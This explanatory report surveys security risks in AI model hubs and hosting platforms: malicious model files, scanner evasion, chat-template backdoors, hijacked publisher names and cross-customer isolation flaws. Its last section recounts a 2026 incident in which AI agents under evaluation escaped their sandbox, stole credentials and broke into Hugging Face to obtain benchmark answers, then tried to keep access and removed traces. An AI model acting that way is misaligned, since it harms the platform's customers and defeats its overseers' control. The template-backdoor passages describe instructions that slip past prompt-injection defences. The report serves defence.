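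The real miss rates may be higher. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from earlier studies that had found them on Hugging Face with scanners, so the test contains hardly any malware of a kind that scanners cannot detect. The researchers made the other two to get past scanners. The harmless models came from 16 libraries that define their own types of model, which are more likely to need unusual functions, so the error rates in the last column are probably higher than a user of ordinary models would see.

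Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are this rare. Suppose a hub holds 100,000 pickle models and 40 of them are malicious, the rate in the JFrog study. At its rates in this test, ModelScan would catch about 36 of the 40 and also flag about 6,300 harmless models. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, for the reason just given, but still far higher than the number of real finds. Users who often see warnings on harmless models learn to ignore the warnings. Hugging Face's scanner marked a language-analysis model with over a million downloads as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read through its operations and its library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

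Restricted loaders have a similar problem. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that the team could examine, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models open. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless test models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and added only about 2% to the loading time. About a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load, so users will be tempted to turn PickleBall off too.

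Kellas and colleagues left open whether someone could write a malicious file that obeyed a restricted loader's rules. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues claimed to have done it, and to be the first to get past PyTorch's loader. They tested three new attacks on ten scanners and four hubs. The most successful had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners, up to 50% higher than earlier attacks. The researchers made the test files themselves, so the rate does not measure how often criminals succeed. But the result undermines the assumption that a list of approved functions is enough. Such a list only names trusted functions, and existing tools did not check that the Python installation behind those names was intact. The researchers recommend adding that check.

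A more basic weakness of blocklists is that their authors must anticipate every Python package that can run code, and more than a hundred publicly available ones can. Each disclosed evasion, including nullifAI, has led to a fix and then to another evasion. Scanners are still worth running because they stop careless attackers and old malware with little effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

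### Code and instructions beside the weights

A rule that allows only safetensors files would have blocked the pickle attacks that JFrog and ReversingLabs found. It would not have helped anyone who followed the instructions in the fake OpenAI repository, because safetensors protects only the weights file and the malware was in a separate script.

A settings file can describe a model with a standard design, but a laboratory that invents a new way of processing text must also publish the Python code for it. In Hugging Face's popular Transformers library, the user permits this code by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads the code and runs it with the same access to the computer that the user has. A user who only wants the model to work may turn the setting on without thinking about what it allows.

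Siddiq and colleagues studied this practice in around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs, including Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. They selected most of the repositories by a label for custom code or by file names that loading software usually looks for. The count therefore covers repositories with code that may run, and most of that code is presumably benign. Because many repositories contain old or unused scripts, they traced which ones could run during loading. They also read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many developers rely on unsafe defaults and remain confused about what the setting does.

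An attacker can exploit the setting by copying a good model, adding malicious code and presenting the result as an improved version. Taking over a respected publisher's account is more effective, because users already trust the name. Siddiq and colleagues also warn that an attacker might change the code after it leaves the hub, in intermediaries such as mirrors and caches. An altered copy in the user's own cache will run each time they load the model, even while the original on the hub remains clean.

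Converting old models to safetensors is risky because the conversion service must open the pickle file to get the weights out, and a malicious pickle file can attack the service. An intruder who controls the converter can change the files it produces, and users will trust those files because of their format. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors with a malicious PyTorch model. A converter should open each file on an isolated, temporary machine, with no credential that can alter other people's repositories.

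Attackers can also hide instructions for the model itself. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A small program called the chat template adds these markers every time someone sends a message. GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Anyone who republishes the file can therefore change the template so that it adds a hidden instruction whenever a particular phrase appears in the user's message.

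Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoors hidden in chat templates on eighteen models and four inference servers. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Attempts to make the models include a web address chosen by the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss of quality, so an ordinary trial would not reveal the change. The altered files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

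When the team gave the models tools, the hidden instructions could also control those tools, and got past every prompt-injection defence in the two test suites. Those defences check text from users and documents, but the template adds its text after that check. In the shop from the first section, a tampered template could therefore add an instruction for the support agent to issue refunds, and a filter on customers' messages would not detect it.

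Older template attacks relied on a bug in one inference program that let templates run commands on the computer, and developers could fix that by confining the template. Attacks that put an instruction to the model in the template need no bug, because templates are meant to add text. A more promising defence is for hubs to compare each upload's template with the original developer's and show users any difference, which would be much easier than judging the intent of every template separately. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates.

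### When a publisher's name changes hands

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of its publisher's name and the model's name, and many programs use this address to download the latest version automatically. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this is unsafe once a publisher deletes their account, because the account name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and wait for existing programs to download it.

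If the publisher deletes the account, programs that use the model stop working, so somebody will probably investigate. Transferring the model first is more dangerous because the programs keep working. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves its models to the buyer's account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old address to the new one, so nobody updates their code. But if a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, the forwarding ends and the programs receive the stranger's model, without any interruption that would alert their owners.

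Saraf and Balassiano found such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services on which customers run models. For each test, they registered one of the names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. Deploying the models through the two services gave them access to the machines that ran them. On Google's service they reached a container with limited scope, and on Microsoft's they got the permissions of the endpoint, the customer's running copy of the model. Flaws in a hosting platform can extend such access to other customers' data.

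Customers of these services may never visit Hugging Face and may assume that Google or Microsoft has checked the file. Google does check, but it had verified a name and could not account for a later change of owner. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publisher had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. The researchers also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They demonstrated the problem and counted exposed projects, but did not describe any criminal use. In September 2025 they still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

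The hub could close this gap by never releasing a used name, or at least by not releasing one to which it still forwards requests. Companies should search their own code, including default settings and example notebooks, for model addresses and check that each publisher still exists.

### Altered weights

An attacker can also change a model's answers by altering its weights, without any code or hidden instructions. They can train the model further on chosen examples, poison the original training data, or edit the weights directly. Usually they want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Fogel and colleagues describe earlier work in which retraining made a model respond to the trigger as though an attacker's text had been added to the request.

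Suppose someone retrains an open model to promise a full refund whenever a message mentions a particular holiday, then uploads it as a version tuned for customer service. A shop downloads it as a safetensors file. A scanner checks that the file is valid and contains no dangerous functions, and correctly passes it. The harmful behaviour is spread over millions or billions of ordinary numbers, and there is no rule for what any of them should be. Trend Micro similarly notes that conventional security tools can examine code but are poorly suited to finding behaviour learned in training.

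Comparing the weights with the original model's would not show whether someone had tampered with them, because honest adaptation changes them too, and rounding them to make the file smaller changes nearly all of them. Testing the model's answers is more useful, but the testers would have to include the trigger by luck, and the attacker can choose an obscure one. The shop's best protection may be its rule that a member of staff approves each refund.

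Researchers have also hidden malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it barely affects the model's output. Even a safetensors file could carry such malware. Nothing in the file can start it, however, so the attacker would need another program on the victim's machine to extract and run it.

### Fixing the version and checking the source

Two further defences are signing, introduced in the first section, and pinning, which tells the software to load one exact version of a repository rather than the latest.

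| Attack | Scanning | Safetensors only | Pinning | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Catches familiar kinds | Stops it | Stops a later swap | Stops changes by outsiders |
| Malicious loading script | Catches some | No effect | Stops a later swap, but not code the script downloads | Stops changes by outsiders, with the same exception |
| Altered chat template | Missed in Fogel and colleagues' test | No effect | Stops a later swap | Stops changes by outsiders |
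| Re-registered publisher name | Catches only familiar malware | Stops pickle code, not altered weights | Stops it | Stops it if users have the old publisher's key |
| Altered weights | No effect | No effect | Stops a later swap | Stops changes by outsiders |

Hugging Face repositories use Git, which gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents and history. A stranger who takes over an abandoned name cannot practically produce a different model with the same identifier, so a program that requests the pinned version should fail to find it instead of loading the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning for this reason. For important systems, they also advise keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage, so that the model remains available if the publisher disappears.

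Pinning offers no protection if the chosen version was already malicious. It can also fail when the pinned files fetch something else. The script in the fake OpenAI repository got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change them without editing the repository, and pinning it would not have protected a user. JFrog mentions a related flaw in the Transformers library, in which a model that seemed harmless caused code from another model to be downloaded and run. A company should therefore pin everything a model loads and block internet access on the machine that loads it.

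To sign a model, the publisher signs a list of the files' hashes with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. This helps most when an intruder has stolen the publisher's upload token, provided the signing key was stored elsewhere. Users should repeat the check when they load the model, because someone may have altered the copy in their cache.

A malicious publisher can sign a model too. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, lists the ReversingLabs case in *nullifAI* under "Trust and Signing", but the accounts that uploaded those two models could have signed them with valid signatures. Signing would have exposed the fake OpenAI repository only to users who knew that OpenAI signs its models and who had its real key. If the hub only displays whatever key the uploader supplies, the check adds very little protection.

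Signatures also become less useful when people convert models. Developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers produce many of the smaller GGUF files that people run. The developer's signature does not match a converted file, so the user has to trust the volunteer as well. Fogel and colleagues point out that ordinary software has standards for recording how a finished program was built from its source, while open models have no equivalent for parts such as templates. For now, a company that needs a compressed model can download the developer's original weights, check them and convert them itself.

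## Flaws between customers on shared model-hosting services

A malicious model endangers the computer of anyone who downloads it. A customer of a hosting platform can also upload such a model and have the platform run it, which endangers the platform's machines and the other customers who share them.

### How one service runs many customers' models

Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, are expensive, and few customers keep one busy all day. Platforms therefore put several customers' models on the same machine. Each model usually runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and restricts what it can see of the computer. Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can allow a container escape, in which a program gets out of its container and onto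 the host machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape from, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

Most platforms group their machines into clusters and manage them with Kubernetes, a program that assigns each container to a machine and restarts any that fail. Kubernetes also stores the containers' credentials, called secrets. Containers that work closely together form a pod and share one network connection. Customers' requests wait in a queue until a model is free. A registry stores images, the packaged files from which containers start. Machines rented from a cloud company can query a metadata service, an internal address that provides facts about the machine and temporary credentials for it.

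One queue, registry or cluster often serves every customer, so an attacker who can misuse it may reach other customers' data without escaping from a container.

Model-hosting platforms cannot protect customers from each other by refusing to run their programs, because running them is the service. Hugging Face accepts pickle files, which can run commands as they load. The hosting company Replicate accepts whole containers, and SAP's AI Core runs training code that customers write. On all three, a customer can run any command inside their own container, so the other customers' safety depends on what those commands can reach.

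### A container that could use its host's identity

In 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz published its tests of two Hugging Face services. One, the Inference API, let people try out models from the hub. The researchers added their own code to a copy of GPT-2, uploaded it as a private model and sent it a request. The service ran pickle files even when Hugging Face's scanner had marked them as dangerous.

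The code ran in a container on Amazon's cloud, and the container could query the host's metadata service. The researchers used the host's credentials to log in to Kubernetes as the host, which had more rights than their container. This let them list the containers in the cluster and read secrets, which was enough for lateral movement. Wiz called the underlying setting a fairly common mistake and an insecure default. It recommends a newer version of the metadata service that limits how many network steps a reply can travel, so that it reaches the host but not a container.

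The second service, Spaces, hosts customers' applications. A customer supplies a recipe, and Hugging Face builds an image from it and runs the image. The researchers found the running application well isolated, but the recipe's commands also ran during the build, on a different machine. That machine could connect to an internal registry that also held other customers' images, and the researchers could download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have carried out a supply-chain attack inside the platform by replacing another customer's application with an altered one. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

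According to Wiz's summary, the researchers could have reached other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. Hugging Face said that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack, divided up the areas where models run and begun scanning continuously for weaknesses. It considered banning pickle but kept it, with warnings, because so many users still relied on the format. That left the separation between customers as the main protection against a malicious file. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face followed a similar route.

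### A shared request queue

Replicate's containers were better isolated. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz researchers uploaded a malicious container and gained administrator rights inside it. They could not easily escape to the host and had no Kubernetes account, but their container shared a network connection with another in the same pod. This second container, which Replicate calls the director, sends the model its instructions and communicates with the rest of the platform. It had an open, unencrypted connection to a database that held the queue of requests from many customers.

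The researchers did not have the database's password, but the director had already logged in. Their container had permission to read and send raw network traffic, so they could insert their own commands into the director's connection. Each item in the queue contained a customer's prompt and an address that the platform notified about the result. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the researchers changed the address on a request from a second account of their own. They received the prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could alter the answer. An attacker could have read the prompts and altered the answers of every Replicate customer.

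Three Replicate staff members, posting as nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), wrote in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that they had known internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, Replicate removed raw network permissions from all model containers, less than a day after Wiz suggested it but just over two weeks after the first report. From 20 February, it also encrypted internal traffic from the pods that run models. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a container that only read the traffic would have left few traces.

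### An internal network that trusted everyone inside

Companies use SAP AI Core to train and run models, and often connect it to their data elsewhere. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers ran their own code on the service from an ordinary customer account, without exploiting a flaw. All of their container's traffic had to pass through a proxy program, which blocked most of the network. SAP also refused containers with dangerous settings, such as running as administrator. But it allowed a container to run under the same user number as the proxy, whose own traffic was exempt from the restrictions.

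Once past the proxy, the researchers found several internal services that required no login. One exposed its settings, including keys to a store of logs. Six shared file systems contained training data and code in folders labelled by customer. An old service for installing software on the cluster also accepted commands from anyone on the network. The researchers used it to start a container with full administrator rights over the cluster. Those rights let them read the secrets that customers had stored there, but they queried only their own account's, which included keys to its Amazon storage, SAP database and image registry. An attacker could have used such keys to move from SAP into customers' accounts with other companies.

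SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant secrets on 16 February 2024, three weeks after Wiz reported it. Twelve days later Wiz's researchers got past the repair with two new flaws, and by 15 May SAP had fixed everything they had reported. Wiz said no customer data had been compromised, and argued that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. The researchers got past the first repair quickly, which supports this argument, because closing one gap in the proxy still left others to look for.

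### A flaw in Nvidia's container software

Each of these platforms made its own mistakes, but a flaw in software that many platforms use exposes all of them at once. Most services that run models in containers on Nvidia's processors need the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects a container to the host's graphics processors. It does this by running small helper programs on the host, with administrator rights, each time a container starts.

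Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in one of these helpers, CVE-2025-23266. Container images can include environment variables, which are settings that affect how programs behave. The helper inherited these settings from the image, so the image's author could make it load their own code and take control of the host. Privileged programs can avoid this class of weakness by starting with a clean set of settings and ignoring any from an untrusted source. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) independently gives the same cause.

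Researchers reported the flaw to Nvidia at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. It also affects Nvidia's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, but sources differ on the last vulnerable version. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, gives 25.3.0, while Wiz gives 25.3.1, so it is safer to treat both as vulnerable. Administrators who cannot upgrade can switch off the faulty helper.

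Nvidia scored the flaw 9.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* gave the same score but rated the flaw "Important", one grade below "Critical", because an attacker must already be able to run something in a container on the machine. That rating makes sense for a company that runs only its own containers, but on a hosting platform every customer meets the condition by signing up. For the same reason, Wiz advised operators to prioritize machines that run images from outsiders, whether or not those machines face the internet.

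MITRE's record includes an assessment by the US cyber-security agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. The assessment is dated 18 July 2025, a day after the record's publication, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit a year earlier, and *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how the two researchers used it on real services. The toolkit checked where a container's files would go before attaching them, but attaching one file could change where the next one went. At Replicate, the flaw gave the researchers access to the host, where they found the password to the same shared queue. Replicate's earlier repairs had blocked one route to the queue, but it still served many customers. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines,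 and these credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

### What researchers found in 2026

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the largest recent set of tests, covering 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out graphics processors. The researchers ran the tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. They used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and AI models with their normal safety restrictions.

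On some clusters, the team could see information about other customers through badly separated networks, storage or monitoring screens. They escaped from containers and virtual machines, and read other customers' data from services that handled requests to models. On one provider's service, they combined several weaknesses to run commands in another customer's environment, demonstrating this with two accounts of their own. The customers whose information they could see included banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.

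SemiAnalysis tested clusters that the providers had given it, so the results may not represent the whole market. Every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or had SemiAnalysis verify one before publication.

In one of these clusters, the provider used vCluster, a product that gives each customer a separate copy of the Kubernetes control software, but the customers' containers still ran on shared machines. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster blames the provider for ignoring its advice to use a mode with private machines. It also says that all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date and that the Kubernetes agent on each machine was reachable from the internet. vCluster sells the private mode, but SemiAnalysis also recommends it.

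Some leaks required neither an escape nor a wrong permission. In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that customers of its Containers service could have read data that earlier workloads had left on disk. According to SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage*, Cloudflare returned deleted containers' disk space to a shared pool without wiping it. A new customer who wrote a little data to a block could read up to 60 kilobytes of old data in the rest of it, including fragments of databases. The flaw also affected a service that runs code for AI agents. Cloudflare turned wiping back on, cleared the affected disks and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

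Google's Vertex AI had a different weakness. According to Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 could replace a customer's model in the roughly two and a half seconds between its upload and Google's systems reading it. Once the customer deployed the model, the researchers' code ran and obtained a Google infrastructure credential with broad access, which let them read the model files of other deployments. A customer who uploaded only harmless files could still have run someone else's code.

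Virtual machines have also failed to keep customers separate. In October 2026 Vercel, a company that rents isolated environments for running code, confirmed a flaw in KVM, the Linux technology beneath many cloud providers' virtual machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports the researcher Paulos Yibelo's claim that a program in any virtual machine could take full control of the host and so of other customers' machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw allowed reading of the host's memory on Vercel's live service, but that control of the host was shown only in a laboratory. Reading memory is serious by itself, because a host's memory can contain other customers' data and credentials. Cybernews knew of no confirmed attacks.

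### Servers that answer anyone

An organisation that runs models on its own machines doesn't share them with strangers, but it has to secure them itself. vLLM's API key leaves gaps in protection, and the supporting programs around an inference server can also be open to unauthorised access.

Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 graphics-processor servers whose monitoring tool accepted requests from anyone on the internet. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations, nearly half of them in the United States, and the hardware was worth around $100 million. Outsiders could see which processors an organisation had and how heavily it used them. A flaw in the tool, CVE-2026-47483, also let outsiders crash the tool without logging in. A crash would hide faults from the operators and might slow the models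 on the same machine. Nvidia has released a fix.

Scans like this typically send a harmless request to many internet addresses and count the replies that identify the program. Headlines tend to draw more conclusions from these counts than they support. Only hundreds of the 2,000 servers were at risk from the crash flaw. An open monitoring tool also does not prove that the inference server beside it is open, or that anyone has attacked either. Some addresses may be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. A scan from the internet also misses every service that is open only to an internal network, which is where the researchers found SAP's unprotected installation service.

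### How far the defences go

The flaws in Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and Nvidia's toolkit were different enough that no single defence would have stopped all of them.

| Defence | Hugging Face | Replicate's queue | SAP's internal network | Nvidia's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine for each customer | Helps only if the machine's identity has few rights | No effect | No effect | Keeps the attacker away from other customers' containers |
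| A cluster for each customer | Confines the stolen identity, but not the registry | Helps only if each cluster has its own queue | Confines the cluster takeover, but not the shared files | Helps only if clusters share no machines |
| Blocked metadata service | Stops the route through the Inference API | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Authentication by default | Protects the registry | No effect, since the director had already logged in | Protects the files and the installation service | No effect |

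Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, because it assumes that containers will sometimes fail. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, software that sits between a container and the host's kernel. Nanos and colleagues go further and consider virtual machines on shared hardware a bad design if they are the only barrier. They ask whether one mistake is enough to expose another customer's data. The KVM flaw is evidence for their view, although such flaws are much rarer than careless settings. The safest arrangement is to rent whole machines, as the leading AI laboratories do, usually giving the operator no more than read access. Small customers who use a model for a few minutes a day are unlikely to pay for that.

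Giving each customer a virtual machine does not help much if one cluster manager controls all the machines and an attacker can manipulate it. Azure Container Instances, an older Microsoft service, gave each customer a dedicated virtual machine within a shared Kubernetes cluster, but Unit 42 still found an attack that crossed from one customer to another. The vCluster case had the opposite flaw, with separate control software but shared machines. Operators need to separate both the control software and the machines, and give each customer a separate network.

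Blocking the metadata service and requiring logins on internal services take little work by comparison, and a platform has little excuse for omitting them. Keeping these settings correct on thousands of machines is harder. Hedgehog, which sells networking software, objects that most of SemiAnalysis's advice requires operators to configure every host perfectly, forever. It would rather define each customer's boundary once, in the network, and have software apply it everywhere. This would leave fewer places to make a mistake, but a mistake in the one definition would affect every machine. It would also not stop an escape between two containers on the same host.

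Operators can check some of this themselves. vCluster suggests testing whether a machine in one customer's network can contact machines outside it, and whether a machine is set up from scratch before it passes to another customer. Customers can ask about both before they sign, and they can limit the damage from a wrong answer by using keys that have narrow permissions and expire quickly. In the SAP case, the most valuable items were the customers' keys to other clouds, which would have been far less useful to an intruder if they had been limited in this way.

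## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: from a dataset to internal clusters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Starting with a dataset they uploaded to the public hub, they gained administrator rights on internal clusters, copied private source code and read some customers' private data. The researchers who tested hosting platforms, by contrast, stopped once they had shown that they could reach other customers' data.

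### Models looking for test answers

OpenAI gave its full account in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The company had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without the safeguards that normally block such work. An unreleased research model, trained to work persistently, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. During the tests, agents running on these models escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from the internet.

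The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers, and they broke in to get them. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. OpenAI found that the chance of an agent joining the attack could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it was allowed.

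Hugging Face also concluded, from its own evidence, that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The damage is a poor guide to what the access made possible, because the agents were looking for one kind of file. A criminal with the same access would probably have taken much more.

### Why the hub opens uploaded datasets

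Hugging Face's dataset viewer lets people look at a few rows of a dataset before downloading it. Programs called workers, running on Hugging Face's production machines, automatically read uploaded files in many formats and return rows to anyone who asks. As a result, anyone with an account can make those machines process a file of their choosing.

Anyone who uploads a dataset can include a configuration file that the worker uses to read it. The file specifies which files belong to the dataset, what format they are in and where to find them. It contains only names and settings, but the worker acts on them, so a stranger can trigger any feature of the reading software that a setting can switch on. Developers added many of these features for scientists who run the software on their own computers and whose data is spread over thousands of files or several storage services.

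HDF5, a format for large scientific tables, has one such feature. An HDF5 file can keep its numbers in a separate file and record only that file's name. This is safe on a scientist's own computer, since the scientist could open the other file anyway. On a shared worker, an uploader can give the name of a private file on the worker's disk, and the worker will return its contents as if they were rows of the dataset. The uploader could not have read that file directly, so the worker is a confused deputy, as described in the first section.

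Another feature lets the description of where data is stored contain a template in place of a long list of addresses. Jinja2, the program that fills in the template, also evaluates expressions, which can run commands on the computer unless developers restrict them. Hugging Face's worker filled in the uploader's template without this restriction. Developers of one inference program had made the same mistake with chat templates, as the section on malicious model files explained.

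The viewer used a general-purpose library to find the data, and that library evaluated text that an uploader had written, so a stranger's code could run without anyone at Hugging Face deciding to run it. Rapid7 concludes more broadly that models, datasets and loader scripts look like research material but often behave like executable code. A company that scans models carefully may still treat datasets as plain data.

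### From one worker to several clusters

Before they reached Hugging Face, the agents took over an exploit-testing program that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not breached. The program gave the agents a machine to work from, but that machine had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's clusters. The agents also had access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published.

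According to OpenAI, the agents' first successful step inside Hugging Face began at 04:35 on Saturday 11 July (all times UTC), when one of them uploaded an HDF5 dataset. At 04:38 a worker opened it and returned its own private settings, including credentials. The agents also obtained the worker's source code this way. They had only asked the viewer to display a dataset and had not yet run any commands on Hugging Face's machines, so a defender watching only for unfamiliar programs would have seen nothing unusual.

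At 16:07 the same day, nearly eleven and a half hours after the first leak, an agent used the template flaw to run a command on a worker. The source code may have helped the agents find or test the flaw, though neither company has said how much. An agent then installed a small control program on the worker so that agents could keep sending it commands. By the end, they had run code on 41 workers.

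Each worker ran in a container on a machine, or node, in a Kubernetes cluster. An agent on one worker used its Kubernetes access to get into a container with much greater rights on the same node, and from there it took control of the node. This exposed everything else running on it.

Shortly before midnight, an agent used the worker's Kubernetes account to read the credential for a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The credential gave far more access than a dataset worker needed. It let the agent list about 54 destinations, and OpenAI describes the access it gave to one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, although read-only at that stage. Early on Sunday, agents also made changes, starting a container with access to the host's files, processes and network in one connected cluster and another container in a second. OpenAI says the agents went from the first command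 on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Another agent, running on GPT-5.6, used the same template flaw but gained much less access. It executed code on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the node that worker ran on. With these it could read information about the node and its own container, but its attempts to list resources more widely and read the cluster's secrets failed. The agents that got further had used the worker's own account and the access tool, so the credentials' permissions seem to explain the difference. One failed attempt doesn't prove this, because the agent might have found another route if it had continued.

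After reaching the clusters, the agents looked for the test answers. On Sunday 12 July they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file for CyberGym, a related security benchmark, from a user's account. That night they used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's internal network, and early on Monday they copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access that day.

*Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, provides some evidence for the timing from outside the two companies. It describes two public repositories on the hub where the agents stored their working files. The uploads run from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, which fits the hours in which OpenAI says the agents gained their wider access.

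### The size of the campaign

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
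| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, removing traces |

Not all of the 17,600 actions were against Hugging Face. About 4,900 of them, or 28%, date from Thursday and Friday, before the agents entered its production systems. The total also covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, largely from logs that the agents had left on the Modal customer's machine. OpenAI describes agents in several separate test runs, and some of what they did may be missing from those logs.

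Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording to separate a campaign of about four and a half days from the two and a half days spent inside its infrastructure. The shorter period agrees with OpenAI's dates. A company deciding which of its own logs to search would need the longer period, because the preparation on other people's systems began earlier.

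### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July and announced it the next day. On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
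| Attacker | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | An agent in an OpenAI evaluation | Agents in several evaluation runs, using two models |
| Entry through datasets | A loader that ran remote code, and a template in a configuration file | A data file that exposed the worker's files, and a template | The same as on 27 July, plus a file that exposed part of a worker's memory |
| Customer content reached | Still under assessment | Five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmarks | Rows from private datasets, and private benchmark archives |
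| Internal material reached | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Cloud systems, internal network and source code | Production credentials, limited internal data and four code repositories |

Hugging Face's two notices both list the template as an entry point but differ on the second. The company first described both entry points as ways of running code, the second being a dataset loader that fetched code from elsewhere. Eleven days later it replaced the loader with the HDF5 file, which was used to read private files but not to run code. The later account is probably right, because it is based on recovered logs and matches OpenAI's record of what its agents did. The companies had been in contact by then, so their accounts are not fully independent.

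This correction affects what other companies should do, because a dataset with no loading script could still make their workers expose private files. Someone who read only the first notice might ban datasets that come with their own scripts and consider the problem solved. Elastic, a security software company, presents the change as a clarification and lists both versions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives only the earlier one, so both are still circulating.

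The statements about customer content are harder to compare because the companies counted different things. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. It said the only customer records they had read were technical data about searches on the dataset service. OpenAI gave no total but listed individual cases. Besides the 731-megabyte file, agents took a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset, and another read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.

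All of these could belong to Hugging Face's five datasets, but OpenAI does not name the last two sources, so the published details are not enough to confirm this. According to OpenAI, the agent that copied rows from a private dataset put them in a public one, where other people could have read them. The 16-megabyte archive also went into a public dataset, although the agent had encrypted it first.

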